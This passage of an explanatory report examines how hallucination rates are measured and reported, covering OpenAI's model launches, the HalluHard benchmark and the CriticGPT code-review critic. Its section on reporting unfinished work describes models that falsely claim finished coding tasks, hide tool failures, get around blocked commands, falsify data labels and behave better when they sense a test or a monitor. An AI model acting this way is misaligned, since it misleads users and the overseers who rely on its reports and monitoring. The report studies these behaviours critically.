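The table lists the main results. The GPT-5 figures come from its system card. The others come from OpenAI's launch announcements *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra*, and from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The Instant models are the ones most people use in ChatGPT, and GPT-5.6 Sol is Astra's predecessor. A dash means OpenAI didn't specify.

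| New model (and baseline) | Prompts | Web search | Judge | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking (o3) | Resembling real ChatGPT use | On | A judge model | Claims | 12.7% → 4.5% |
| gpt-5-thinking (o3) | Biographies | Off | o3 | Claims | 24.2% → 3.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking (o3) | Biographies | On | o3 | Claims | 5.7% → 1.0% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant ("prior models") | Medicine, law, finance | On / off | – | – | 26.8% / 19.7% lower |
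| GPT-5.3 Instant ("prior models") | Flagged by users | On / off | – | – | 22.5% / 9.6% lower |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (GPT-5.3 Instant) | Medicine, law, finance | – | – | Claims | 52.5% fewer |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (GPT-5.3 Instant) | Flagged by users | – | – | Claims | 37.3% fewer |
| GPT-6 Astra (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Flagged by users | – | – | Responses | "substantially fewer" errors |
| GPT-6 Astra (GPT-5.6 Sol) | "Internal hallucination benchmark" | – | – | – | 12.2% → 4.2% |

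### GPT-5 with and without web search

The biography prompts come from FActScore, a public test. With browsing off, OpenAI found that 24.2% of o3's claims were false, compared with 3.7% of gpt-5-thinking's, a relative drop of 85%. With browsing on, the rates were 5.7% and 1.0%, a relative drop of 82%. The relative drops are almost the same, but the improvement removes more false claims when browsing is off. In a biography with 40 claims, gpt-5-thinking would make about eight fewer false claims than o3 without browsing (40 × 20.5%) and about two fewer with it (40 × 4.7%).

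The size of the drop also depends on the baseline. GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason before answering, got 5.6% of its FActScore claims wrong with browsing off. gpt-5-thinking's error rate is 34% lower than that. The non-reasoning version of GPT-5, gpt-5-main, did slightly worse than GPT-4o, at 6.9%. So a large part of the 85% drop from o3 comes from fixing a problem that GPT-4o didn't have. OpenAI's other reasoning model of that generation, o4-mini, did even worse than o3, at 37.7%.

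The judge, o3, graded both its own answers and its successor's. Its web access reduces the risk that it missed its own mistakes. If it still graded its own answers more leniently, the true drop was larger than the published one.

### Relative drops without the rates

For the two Instant models, OpenAI's announcements give only relative drops. A 52.5% drop could mean the share of false claims fell from 20% to 9.5%, or from 2% to 0.95%. The first would be about ten fewer false claims per hundred claims, and the second about one fewer.

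"Fewer hallucinated claims" is also ambiguous, because a model can make fewer false claims just by writing less. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 Instant's responses as tighter and less wordy. Suppose GPT-5.3 Instant makes 40 claims in a typical answer and four are false, a rate of 10%. If GPT-5.5 Instant makes 25 claims and 1.9 are false on average, it makes 52.5% fewer false claims, but its rate is 7.6%, a drop of only 24%. Shorter answers with fewer errors are still an improvement for someone who wanted a short answer, but they don't mean that each claim is half as likely to be false.

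OpenAI reports that on conversations users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.3 Instant reduced hallucinations by 22.5% with web search and 9.6% without it. The model seems to have improved more at using search results than at recalling facts or recognising the limits of its knowledge. One of OpenAI's examples, a question about the biggest signing of the 2025–26 baseball offseason, fits this pattern. GPT-5.2 Instant named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, which dates from the previous offseason, while GPT-5.3 Instant named Kyle Tucker's contract with the Los Angeles Dodgers. OpenAI describes the older model's answer as stale and less relevant, but it is also a false statement presented as fact.

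An example in the GPT-5.5 Instant announcement shows another problem with counting false claims. A user asks the model to check their work on the equation √(x + 7) = x − 1, which they have wrongly solved as x = 3. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant both first say the work is correct, then substitute 3 into the equation and find that √10 isn't 2. GPT-5.3 Instant then wrongly concludes that the equation has no real solution, while GPT-5.5 Instant finds the faulty step and gives the correct solution, (3 + √33)/2, or about 4.37. OpenAI reasonably prefers GPT-5.5 Instant's answer. But a judge that counts every false claim would penalize both models for approving the user's work, while one that ignores retracted claims would penalize only GPT-5.3 Instant. OpenAI doesn't say which rule it uses.

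### Why the drops can't be multiplied

These results can't be combined into a total reduction. Multiplying the shares of errors left after cuts of 65% (GPT-5), 26.8% (GPT-5.3 Instant) and 52.5% (GPT-5.5 Instant) gives 0.35 × 0.732 × 0.475, or 12%, which implies a total drop of 88%. The first comparison involves reasoning models and the other two involve Instant models, but the calculation would be wrong even without that mismatch.

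Take three invented models and two sets of prompts. The table shows the share of false claims.

| | Medical prompts | Sports prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 20% |
| Model B | 10% | 20% |
| Model C | 10% | 10% |

In a hypothetical example, a company's model A hallucinates on 20% of medical prompts and 20% of sports prompts. When the company launches model B, it reports a 50% drop from A on medical prompts. When it launches model C, it reports a 50% drop from B on sports prompts. Combining the two drops implies that C's rate is a quarter of A's, or 5%. C's actual rate is 10% on both sets, half of A's, because each drop applies only to the prompts on which it was measured.

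The reported drops could be combined by multiplication if the tests used the same prompts, judge, unit and search setting. The two tests on medicine, law and finance might meet these conditions, since GPT-5.3 Instant is the new model in one and the baseline in the other. If they do, the combined drop would be about 65% with web search or 62% without. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the two tests used the same prompts or whether the models in the second test could search the web.

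Even OpenAI's tests on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT use seem to have changed between launches. In the GPT-5 system card, the thinking version of GPT-5 got 4.5% of its claims wrong and made at least one major error in 4.8% of its responses. The GPT-5.2 card, released four months later in December 2025, lists rates of 1.1% and 7.3% for nominally the same GPT-5 model, according to the news site Aigazine. OpenAI had probably changed the prompts, the judge or the way it split answers into claims.

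On the newer test, the drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 was 27%, whereas comparing the original 4.5% with GPT-5.2's 0.8% gives a drop of 82%. GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on the newer test, with errors in 1.5% of claims and 8.8% of responses. Secondhand reports also describe the same GPT-5.2 figure differently. *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post, gives 5.8% as the model's hallucination rate with browsing, while Aigazine gives it as the share of responses with a major error, which is about seven times the share of false claims.

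### The Astra launch

OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on September 3, 2026, took it down and later put it back with different figures. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) traces the changes through archived copies of the page. OpenAI first told Forlini's magazine, Fortune, that a bug in its publishing system had caused the removal, and then that the cause was an internet outage. It eventually said that it couldn't disclose the reason, but that the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures.

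The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

| Version of the page | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Relative drop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 3, 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% | 66% | 8.0 points |
| September 3, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% | 79% | 7.4 points |
| By the evening of September 4 | 4.2% | 12.2% | 66% | 8.0 points |

The middle version was online when most people could first open the page. It made Astra's relative improvement look larger, although the gap in percentage points was slightly smaller.

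An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the run. The spokesperson said the company had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, agreed that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, but wanted companies to report what they had changed in the test.

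Noise of a few percentage points hardly matters for a mathematics score of 98%, but it is about as large as a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Astra had a clearly lower rate than GPT-5.6 Sol in both versions, so the direction of the change is fairly certain. Its size is much less certain, because GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 2.9 times Astra's in one version and 4.7 times in the other. The two models' rates fell and rose together, which looks more like a change in how OpenAI ran the test than like chance.

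The revisions weren't all in Astra's favour. OpenAI raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a health test. On a mathematics test, it lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 from 87.8% to 78%, then raised it to 83%, and the page now shows 87.8% again.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that doing so is "better for their marketing". They also complained that the system card has "barely any details" about the hallucination benchmark and omits even the number of test items.

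This omission matters because the number of items determines how much a rate can vary by luck. For a measured rate p on n independent items, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a rate of 4.2%, the margin of error is about 3.9 percentage points for 100 items, 1.8 for 500 and 0.6 for 5,000. The difference between 4.2% and 2% would be about two answers in a 100-item test, which could easily be chance, but it would be far too large to attribute to chance in a 5,000-item test. Readers who don't know the number of items can't tell which case applies.

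### What the 4.2% probably measures

The benchmark probably measures how often a model is wrong about its own capabilities, rather than about the world. For example, a model might promise to send an email when it has no way of sending one. OpenAI lists the benchmark under "Alignment", next to tests of whether the model gets around restrictions. The accompanying text mentions no test of general factual accuracy, but it describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" in which Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities. The benchmark's rates, 12.2% and 4.2%, differ by a similar factor of 2.9, so the two are probably the same test, though OpenAI doesn't say so.

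A false claim about the model's own abilities is still a hallucination, and it can waste a user's time. But readers will assume that a "hallucination rate" covers facts in general. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's "hallucination rate also fell from 12.2% to 4.2%", without saying what the test covered.

This would also explain how Astra can have a rate of 4.2% here and 51% on *AA-Omniscience*, which tests factual recall. The two rates could both be correct even if the questions were the same, because the *AA-Omniscience* rate leaves out the questions a model answers correctly. If Astra answered 91.8% of the questions correctly, got 4.2% wrong and abstained on 4%, its wrong answers would make up 4.2% of all the questions and 51% of those it didn't answer correctly (4.2 out of 8.2).

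### Factual errors in the GPT-6 models

The hallucination section of the Astra system card describes a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, removed identifying details and had the new models respond. It measured how often responses contained any error and how often they repeated the flagged one. Astra made "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was "significantly less likely" to repeat the flagged ones. The gains were largest when the models had little time to reason. The card's text gives neither the error rates nor the number of conversations.

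These conversations are real, and they contain mistakes that somebody noticed and cared about. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations where hallucination was likely. This selection can also distort the comparison between models. Suppose an old and a new model each make errors in 10% of conversations, but in different ones. Users flag the old model's errors, and the company reruns both models on the flagged conversations. The old model repeats its error in 70% of them, while the new model errs in its usual 10%. The company could then report an 86% drop in errors, although the two models are equally accurate overall.

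The effect on the Astra result depends on which models produced the flagged conversations. If most came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison was biased against it. The bias would be smaller if they came from much older models, though GPT-5.6 Sol might still share more of those models' tendencies than Astra does.

OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the card on September 22 and reported similar improvements over their GPT-5.6 counterparts. This test counts responses that contain an error, so shorter answers could account for part of the improvement. On HealthBench, a test of health advice in the same card, GPT-6 Sol's answers were about 45% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and GPT-6 Luna's were about 35% shorter than its predecessor's. If 2% of claims are false and errors are independent, cutting a response from 20 claims to 11 lowers its chance of containing an error from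 33% to 20%, a 40% drop with no change in the accuracy of each claim. Astra's answers on HealthBench were almost exactly as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's, which makes its improvement more convincing.

### Reporting unfinished work as done

OpenAI's models increasingly carry out tasks such as editing and testing code, and then report on what they did. A false report is a hallucination about the model's own work, and the user may find it harder to spot than a wrong date. The Astra card covers such reports under alignment instead of hallucination.

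In one test, OpenAI chose coding tasks that tend to produce misleading final reports, for instance that the model has completed an action, checked its code or left something running in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's reports were misleading four times as often as Astra's. In another test, the task normally needed web search, but the search tool didn't work. GPT-5.6 Sol's final messages omitted this failure ten times as often as Astra's.

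Like the Instant results, these ratios appear in the text without the underlying rates. The tests also omitted an instruction that OpenAI includes in its products to discourage such behaviour.

The corresponding ratios were nearly 8 and nearly 16 for GPT-6 Sol, and more than 3 and nearly 3 for GPT-6 Luna compared with GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI updated the tests between the Astra and GPT-6 Sol results, so GPT-6 Sol's better-looking ratios are not directly comparable with Astra's. On another updated test, which measures attempts to get around a blocked command, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 5% to 7.3% after the update.

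In a larger experiment, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding tool. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, then had GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each write a new last turn. Another model simulated the tools' responses, using a reconstructed copy of the files. A monitoring model then looked for misbehaviour and rated its severity from 0 to 4.

The monitor gave a low-severity flag (1 or 2) to 19.46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's turns and 13.62% of Astra's, or about 10,550 tasks against 7,380, a drop of 30%. OpenAI lists overclaiming success and overstating confidence as typical low-severity behaviour, but the flags also cover other faults, such as sending data where it shouldn't go, so 13.62% is a rough upper limit on how often the monitor caught Astra making false reports. Flags for deception and for concealed uncertainty also became less common. In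 a similar run on 50,319 tasks, the rate fell from 19.67% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 14.80% for GPT-6 Sol.

The 30% drop on everyday tasks is much smaller than the fourfold difference on tasks chosen to provoke faults. The 30% figure covers many kinds of fault, so the drop in false reports alone could be larger or smaller. The overall figure is still the better guide to what a programmer would notice, because OpenAI didn't choose the everyday tasks to provoke faults.

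The simulation may make Astra look better behaved than it is, for two reasons. First, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model may behave better when it suspects a test. Astra still showed less serious misbehaviour when OpenAI excluded these cases, but OpenAI doesn't report the same check for low-severity flags. Second, the monitor judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, where OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information. Part of the drop in flags may therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

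Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, also found a large improvement on a different task, a simulated research job that involved labelling data. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked about the falsified labels afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim or failed to correct it. Apollo warned that the low rate is weak evidence of how Astra behaves elsewhere, because Astra was often aware that it was being tested.

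The improvement may not have lasted in GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a report by the news site The New Stack that OpenAI's own tests found the model twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen notes that the headline doesn't specify what it was compared with. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports early testers' complaints that the new models stopped before a task was finished. OpenAI replied that some of the reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. Stopping early is a hallucination only if the model also reports that it has finished, so these complaints are weaker evidence than the test result.

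### What Anthropic and Google publish

Anthropic treats much of this as a question of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the faults the company tracks, including input hallucination, important omissions and wrongly disclaiming tool results. *Section 4a* of the notes reports "dramatic reductions" in hallucinated inputs and in misleading claims about the model's own actions. Google DeepMind has released factual tests that other developers can run, including SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Grounding, which checks whether a supplied document supports a long answer. Anthropic's audit and OpenAI's tests on users' conversations are closer to everyday use, but outsiders can't repeat them or run a competitor's model on the same prompts.

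## HalluHard: hallucination in long conversations, with and without web search

Web search has made many older factual tests too easy. With search, GPT-5-thinking answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, which is close to the best possible score because about 3% of the test's reference answers are probably wrong. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test. A model answers three related questions in a row and must cite a source for its factual claims, and a judge model then looks up the sources.

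### How the test works

The test has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on coding. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of AI tools for legal research. One is whether a witness may testify that a mechanic accused of assault talked the night before about visiting his mother 1,000 miles away. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and the medical questions from clinical guidelines. The papers and guidelines were all old enough that the models could have seen them in training. Half of the papers had more than 1,000 citations and half had 5 to 30.

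Another language model plays the user. It reads the conversation so far and writes a natural follow-up question, then does the same after the next reply. The model being tested sees the whole conversation each time. The follow-ups depend on the tested model's replies, so the conversation differs from model to model.

In law, research and medicine, the grading has four steps:

1. A model lists the claims in each response together with the sources cited for them. It skips claims that have no citation.
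2. A second model searches the web in up to five rounds, usually opening up to two web pages and one PDF per round, and stops when it has enough evidence.
3. The system selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. The judge, GPT-5-mini in its reasoning mode, decides whether the source is real and whether it supports the claim. If the judge can't decide, a model that runs its own web searches takes over.

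To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of these three domains and graded five claims per response, for at most 1,500 claims per model and domain. A long response therefore counts no more than a short one with five claims.

Checking a claim against the full source can prevent a wrong verdict. SAFE, an older checking system, uses only the short snippets on a search results page. It rejected a correct claim about leptoquarks, a type of hypothetical particle, because the snippets didn't include the relevant detail, which the HalluHard judge found in the cited article.

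### Real sources that don't support the claim

HalluHard counts a claim as hallucinated if its reference or its content fails. The reference fails if the judge can't find the source or the citation details are wrong. The content fails if the source doesn't fully support the claim. In one example, a model cites the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires questions whose answers don't change over time.

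The table shows both failure rates for the research questions, as shares of cited claims. The two overlap because a claim with a failed reference normally fails on content too. The last column subtracts reference failures from all hallucinated claims, leaving the claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

| Model | Reference fails | Content fails | Hallucinated (either) | Real source, unsupported claim |
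|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 23% |

Web search removed most of the bad references for both models. But GPT-5.2-thinking still cited real sources that didn't support the claim for about 46% of its claims, almost the same share as without search. When a reference was real, the chance that it supported the claim rose from about 34% to 51% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from about 26% to 76% for Opus.

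Fan and colleagues point out that the models can't open PDFs directly from search results, so they may cite a paper without having read the relevant part. GPT cited more research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, which are probably easier to open and summarise. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from its choice of sources. Those sources would suit someone who wants a supported statement better than a researcher who needs the original paper.

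A reference can fail even when its source is real. The judge rejected one citation of a real article because it gave the last page as 644 instead of 645. The reference failure rates therefore overstate how often the models made up a source.

### Results with and without search

The first three columns below give the share of cited claims that were hallucinated. The coding column gives the share of responses with at least one hallucination.

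| Model | Medicine | Research | Law | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 83.8% | 87.3% | 46.9% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 74.0% | 75.3% | 33.5% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 48.8% | 52.6% | 35.6% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6% | 84.0% | 44.8% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.2% | 29.6% | 33.0% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
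| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.9% | 84.1% | 46.0% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| GLM-4.7-thinking | 90.9% | 90.7% | 67.7% | 59.2% | 77.1% |

The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported that Opus with search hallucinated in about 30% of "cases". That figure averages three rates measured per claim with a coding rate measured per response, so it isn't a percentage of either claims or responses. Without coding, the averages with search are 30.6% for Opus and 45.7% for GPT-5.2-thinking, and Opus's lead grows from 8 points to 15.

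The newest models tested came out in December 2025, so these rates may not describe the best models available now.

With search, the hallucination rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2-thinking in law and for Opus in coding, though both increases are small enough to be chance. Reasoning made a bigger difference than search in GPT-5.2's legal answers. Without search, its rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The main results use medium effort, so in law the model did better at high effort without search than at medium effort with it. Opus stayed at about 45% at every effort level, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better overall than its non-reasoning counterpart.

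### Errors carried from one turn to the next

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates tend to rise over the three turns. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes, as in the snowballing described earlier, but across several replies instead of within one. In HalluHard, nobody corrects the model between turns. The simulated user is told to build on what has already come up, so the next question could be about a court case the model invented.

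As evidence, Fan and colleagues counted how many incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later in the research conversations. GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (20%) without reasoning and 19 of 152 (12.5%) with reasoning. Opus repeated 10 of 256 (4%).

By these counts, some wrong references came back, but most did not. A mistake can also mislead a model without reappearing as a citation, so the counts may understate the effect of earlier mistakes. Another possible explanation is the difficulty of the follow-up questions. In law, the simulated user is told to ask specific questions about precedents, cases or principles, so the third question may be harder than the first. Correcting the model's earlier replies and then asking the same follow-up would separate the two explanations.

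### Hallucinations in code

The coding questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir. One asks for five Scala libraries that implement a gossip protocol, a way for computers in a group to keep each other up to date. Code rarely comes with citations, so the judge looks for three other kinds of hallucination:

- A command installs a package or version that doesn't exist, such as `pip install pandas-pro==9.4.1`.
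- The code imports a package that doesn't exist, or something that a real package doesn't contain, as in `from numpy import dataframe`.
- The code calls a function that doesn't exist or gives a real function an argument it doesn't accept, as in `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)`.

GPT-5-mini, with web search, judges each response as a whole. Checking each function call separately would produce false alarms, because programs often define their own functions, which a web search would not find. A single hallucination fails the response, so one wrong argument counts as much as a program built around a nonexistent library. Code that uses only real functions but has a logic error can pass.

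Opus with search scored 29.0% on coding and 29.6% on research, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the coding figure is a share of responses and the research figure is a share of claims. If a research response made five claims, and each independently had a 29.6% chance of being hallucinated, about 83% of such responses would contain at least one hallucination (1 − 0.704⁵). Errors probably cluster in the same responses, which would lower that figure, but Opus almost certainly still did much better at coding than at research.

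Function-call errors were more common than installation or import errors. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because function names appear all over the web, while details of how the functions behave often appear only in full source texts. Most models also did best in Python, the most widely used of the four languages. GPT-5 without reasoning hallucinated in 29% of its Python responses, compared with 62% for Elixir and 63% for Scala. With reasoning, its rates fell to 49% for Elixir and 41% for Scala but rose to 35% for Python. GPT-5.2's Python rate also rose with reasoning, from 23% to 30%. Each Python figure comes from only 150 responses, so the increases could be due to chance.

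In coding, unlike the other domains, the hallucination rate fell in later turns. The conversations usually began with a broad request to build something and moved on to a narrow one, such as fixing a function, which gave the model fewer opportunities to invent things. This is mildly encouraging for code review, where a model comments on a limited change. But the test measures invented packages and functions, and a reviewer can misread a diff without inventing either.

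### How reliable the judge is

Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check about 120 claims from ten research responses, which took around ten hours. The two agreed on 92.5% of the content verdicts. The judge's verdicts matched their consensus 87.9% of the time on content and 97.0% of the time on references. In law, another person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 86% of the content verdicts, though seeing the decisions may have influenced the reviewer. The published checks don't cover coding.

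Judging is an easier task for GPT-5-mini than answering the research questions, because as a judge it has the source to read. It hallucinated in 92.6% of its own cited claims on those questions, but it answered them without search and with minimal reasoning.

The judge makes mistakes in both directions. It rejected a claim about the psychologist Carol Dweck's advice on learning because the claim included sample questions for physics students that weren't in her book. It also accepted a claim about puns in trademarks that went further than the cited court opinion. If the judge is wrong about 12% of supported claims and 12% of unsupported ones, a measured hallucination rate of 30% would correspond to a true rate of about 24%, and a measured 84% to about 95%. Errors of this size wouldn't explain Opus's improvement with search on research questions.

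### Hard questions and ordinary use

These rates are a poor estimate of how often a chatbot states something false in an ordinary conversation. Without web search, 3.7% of gpt-5-thinking's claims in biographies were false in OpenAI's test, while the same model's hallucination rate on HalluHard's research questions was 87.3%. Many of HalluHard's questions are about obscure material, and the citation requirement pushes models to supply precise details, down to the page number in legal cases. A claim can also be true even though the cited source doesn't support it, as the advice for physics students may well be. The rates are more relevant to a lawyer or student who asks for an answer with sources and plans to rely on them.

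A smaller experiment suggests that obscurity affects hallucination more than subject matter does. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about little-known facts and things that don't exist. Some were about real but obscure artworks, such as Abir Karmakar's "Surface 6", and others were about invented ones, such as "Fragments of the Lost Meridian". Models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more on the obscure real ones. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* calls this a "dangerous middle zone", where a model has enough information to attempt an answer but has to guess the details. The models also abstained far more on these short questions than in the long conversations, so asking for a detailed, cited answer may make models less likely to abstain.

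## CriticGPT and Codex: training a code reviewer without teaching it to invent bugs

A model trained to find bugs can also learn to report bugs that don't exist. OpenAI met this problem with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how OpenAI built and tested it. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, but the raters were missing mistakes, and CriticGPT was meant to help them find more.

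CriticGPT reads a programming question and an answer, quotes parts of the code and comments on each. In one example, the task is to write a Python function that opens only files inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checks that the file's path starts with `/safedir`. CriticGPT correctly flags that files in a folder with a similar name, such as `/safedir2`, would also pass the check. Another of its comments, that opening the file in read-only mode "could create unintended vulnerabilities", greatly overstates the problem.

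### Planting bugs

To train the critic, OpenAI needed code with known bugs and judgements of how well a critique dealt with them. The process had four steps:

1. A contractor edits an answer from ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review. OpenAI asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractor compares four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth consists of the contractor's own bug descriptions.
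3. A reward model, which is a model that predicts human ratings, learns from the contractors' overall rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning makes critiques that score well with the reward model more likely.

Contractors also rated four specific qualities of each critique on a scale from 1 to 7:

- **Inserted bug caught:** whether the critique points out the planted bug.
- **Comprehensiveness:** whether it covers all the clear and severe problems, including any that nobody planted.
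- **Invented problems:** whether it contains at least one fake problem.
- **Nitpicks:** whether it contains at least one trivial complaint.

Bugs caught and comprehensiveness resemble recall, while avoiding invented problems and nitpicks resembles precision. A longer critique has more chances to catch or invent a bug, so length tends to improve the recall measures and worsen the precision measures.

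Contractors agreed more often about whether a critique had caught a known bug than about its other qualities. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests. But knowing about one bug doesn't help a contractor decide whether the critique's other complaints are real. If a contractor believes an invented bug is real, the reward model may learn to favour critiques that invent bugs.

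### The model, the human and the team

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors with a median of five years' Python experience. The contractors could run the code and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT, when asked for a critique, both caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the contractors making fewer comments and partly to their unfamiliarity with some of the Python libraries.

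Planted bugs aren't typical of the mistakes models make, so a second test used bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself. These were easier to find, since a person had already caught each one. The preferences were less lopsided:

| Critiques compared | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a human | 62.8% |
| A human with CriticGPT against a human alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% |

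In the human-and-model teams, contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, often deleting comments and less often adding their own. The teams were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone but invented fewer problems. Contractors working alone invented the fewest problems and were the least thorough. ChatGPT invented more problems than CriticGPT.

OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". The 60% is the preference rate in the table, where 50% would mean no difference. It doesn't mean the teams found 60% more bugs.

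Another experiment gives a rough idea of how often CriticGPT's reports were useful. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of the answers to a similar degree. CriticGPT was therefore probably finding real errors that people had missed, but about three quarters of its reports didn't identify a problem that the second rater considered serious.

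The critic was less useful on hard competition problems. Contractors had to choose between a program that passed its tests and one that failed, and CriticGPT's help made no significant difference.

### Trading thoroughness against invented bugs

Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT more precise, but it also made its critiques shorter, and on ChatGPT's own bugs they could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues compensated with a search that makes the model keep looking for problems:

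1. The program inserts the marker that begins a quotation, so the model has to quote some code and comment on it. It samples four versions.
2. The reward model scores the versions, and the program keeps the best two.
3. The program makes the model add another quotation and comment to each, again sampling four versions of each. It repeats the scoring and extension until it has done four rounds of sampling.

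The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 8, for a total of 28. The program then picks the critique with the highest value of

reward score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

In this made-up example, a program has four real bugs, and the search has produced three candidate critiques, each with one comment per quoted passage.

| Critique | Real bugs | Invented bugs | Reward score | Total, bonus 0 | Total, bonus 0.3 | Total, bonus 0.5 |
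|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | **2.0** | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Medium | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | **2.5** | 3.1 |
| Long | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 | **3.5** |

With no bonus, the search picks the short critique, which has 100% precision and 25% recall. A bonus of 0.3 selects the medium one (67% precision, 50% recall), and 0.5 selects the long one (50% precision, 75% recall). The bonus is the same for a real bug and an invented one, so only the reward score can favour the real one. If the reward model can't tell them apart, a higher bonus adds comments without favouring real bugs.

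OpenAI could therefore choose a balance between thoroughness and precision without retraining the critic. The critic's standard setting produced four quoted passages on average. Adding the same search to ChatGPT made its critiques more thorough but never very precise, so training the critic had made better combinations of the two possible. The human-and-model teams made fewer false claims than CriticGPT at a similar level of thoroughness.

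McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for collecting ratings, and they acknowledged that CriticGPT still invented bugs at a high rate. They had tested it only on short pieces of code, without the rest of the program.

### When a comment is worth posting

By December 2025, OpenAI was using an AI reviewer on all its own pull requests and on more than 100,000 external ones a day. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes training this reviewer as part of OpenAI's Codex models, which also write code. The team deliberately gave up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a tool that is slow or raises too many false alarms.

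Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

p × B − V − (1 − p) × F

where p is the chance that the comment is right, B the benefit of catching the bug, V the cost of checking the comment and F the extra damage done by a false alarm. Rearranging this shows that a comment is worth posting when

p > (V + F) / (B + F)

They give no figures for the costs and call their chosen balance an "opinionated guess". Suppose checking a comment takes a developer 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 15.

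| Possible finding | Time saved if it is real | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
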